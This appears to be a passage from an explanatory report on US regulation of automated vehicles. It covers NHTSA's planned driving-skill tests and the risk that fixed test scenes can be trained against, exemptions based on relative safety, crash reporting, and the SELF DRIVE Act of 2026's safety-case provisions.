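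Work on driving performance has only begun. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) dates its start to 10 March. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned request for public comments on how to assess automated cars, scheduled for October 2026. NHTSA expects to define driving skills, tests for them, and measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each skill.

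By law, the tests must be objective, and manufacturers must be able to make sure that their cars comply. This protects manufacturers from arbitrary decisions, but it may make it hard to test a policy against opponents it did not train with. If a manufacturer knows exactly how the other cars in a test will move, it can train a policy against them, and passing then supports only the first of the six claims in the table. NHTSA could reduce the problem by publishing a random scene generator instead of a fixed list of scenes, although a policy could still specialise in the type of driver that the generator produces.

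American law already uses a relative safety claim. A manufacturer whose car doesn't meet an existing standard, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, can apply to NHTSA for an exemption. One of the four grounds is that the car's overall safety is at least equal to that of vehicles without an exemption. NHTSA now sets operating conditions that it can change later, so a company might start with slow driving in a small area and expand as the technology develops. This approach suits a driving policy whose failure rate outside those conditions is unknown, as long as each expansion depends on new evidence.

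NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes. Between June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports help investigators find faults, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of miles driven.

As introduced in February, the U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar companies from selling an automated car without a safety case. It would have to describe where the car can drive, how the manufacturer analysed hazards, and the criteria used to judge the car's performance. A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

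Under the draft bill, manufacturers would have to give the regulator their safety case only on request. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called this provision "problematic" at a hearing covered by Smart Cities Dive. His objection is strong because the bill lets manufacturers choose their own criteria. If nobody outside the company routinely reads the safety case, nobody is likely to notice when its evidence comes from a single kind of simulated driver.
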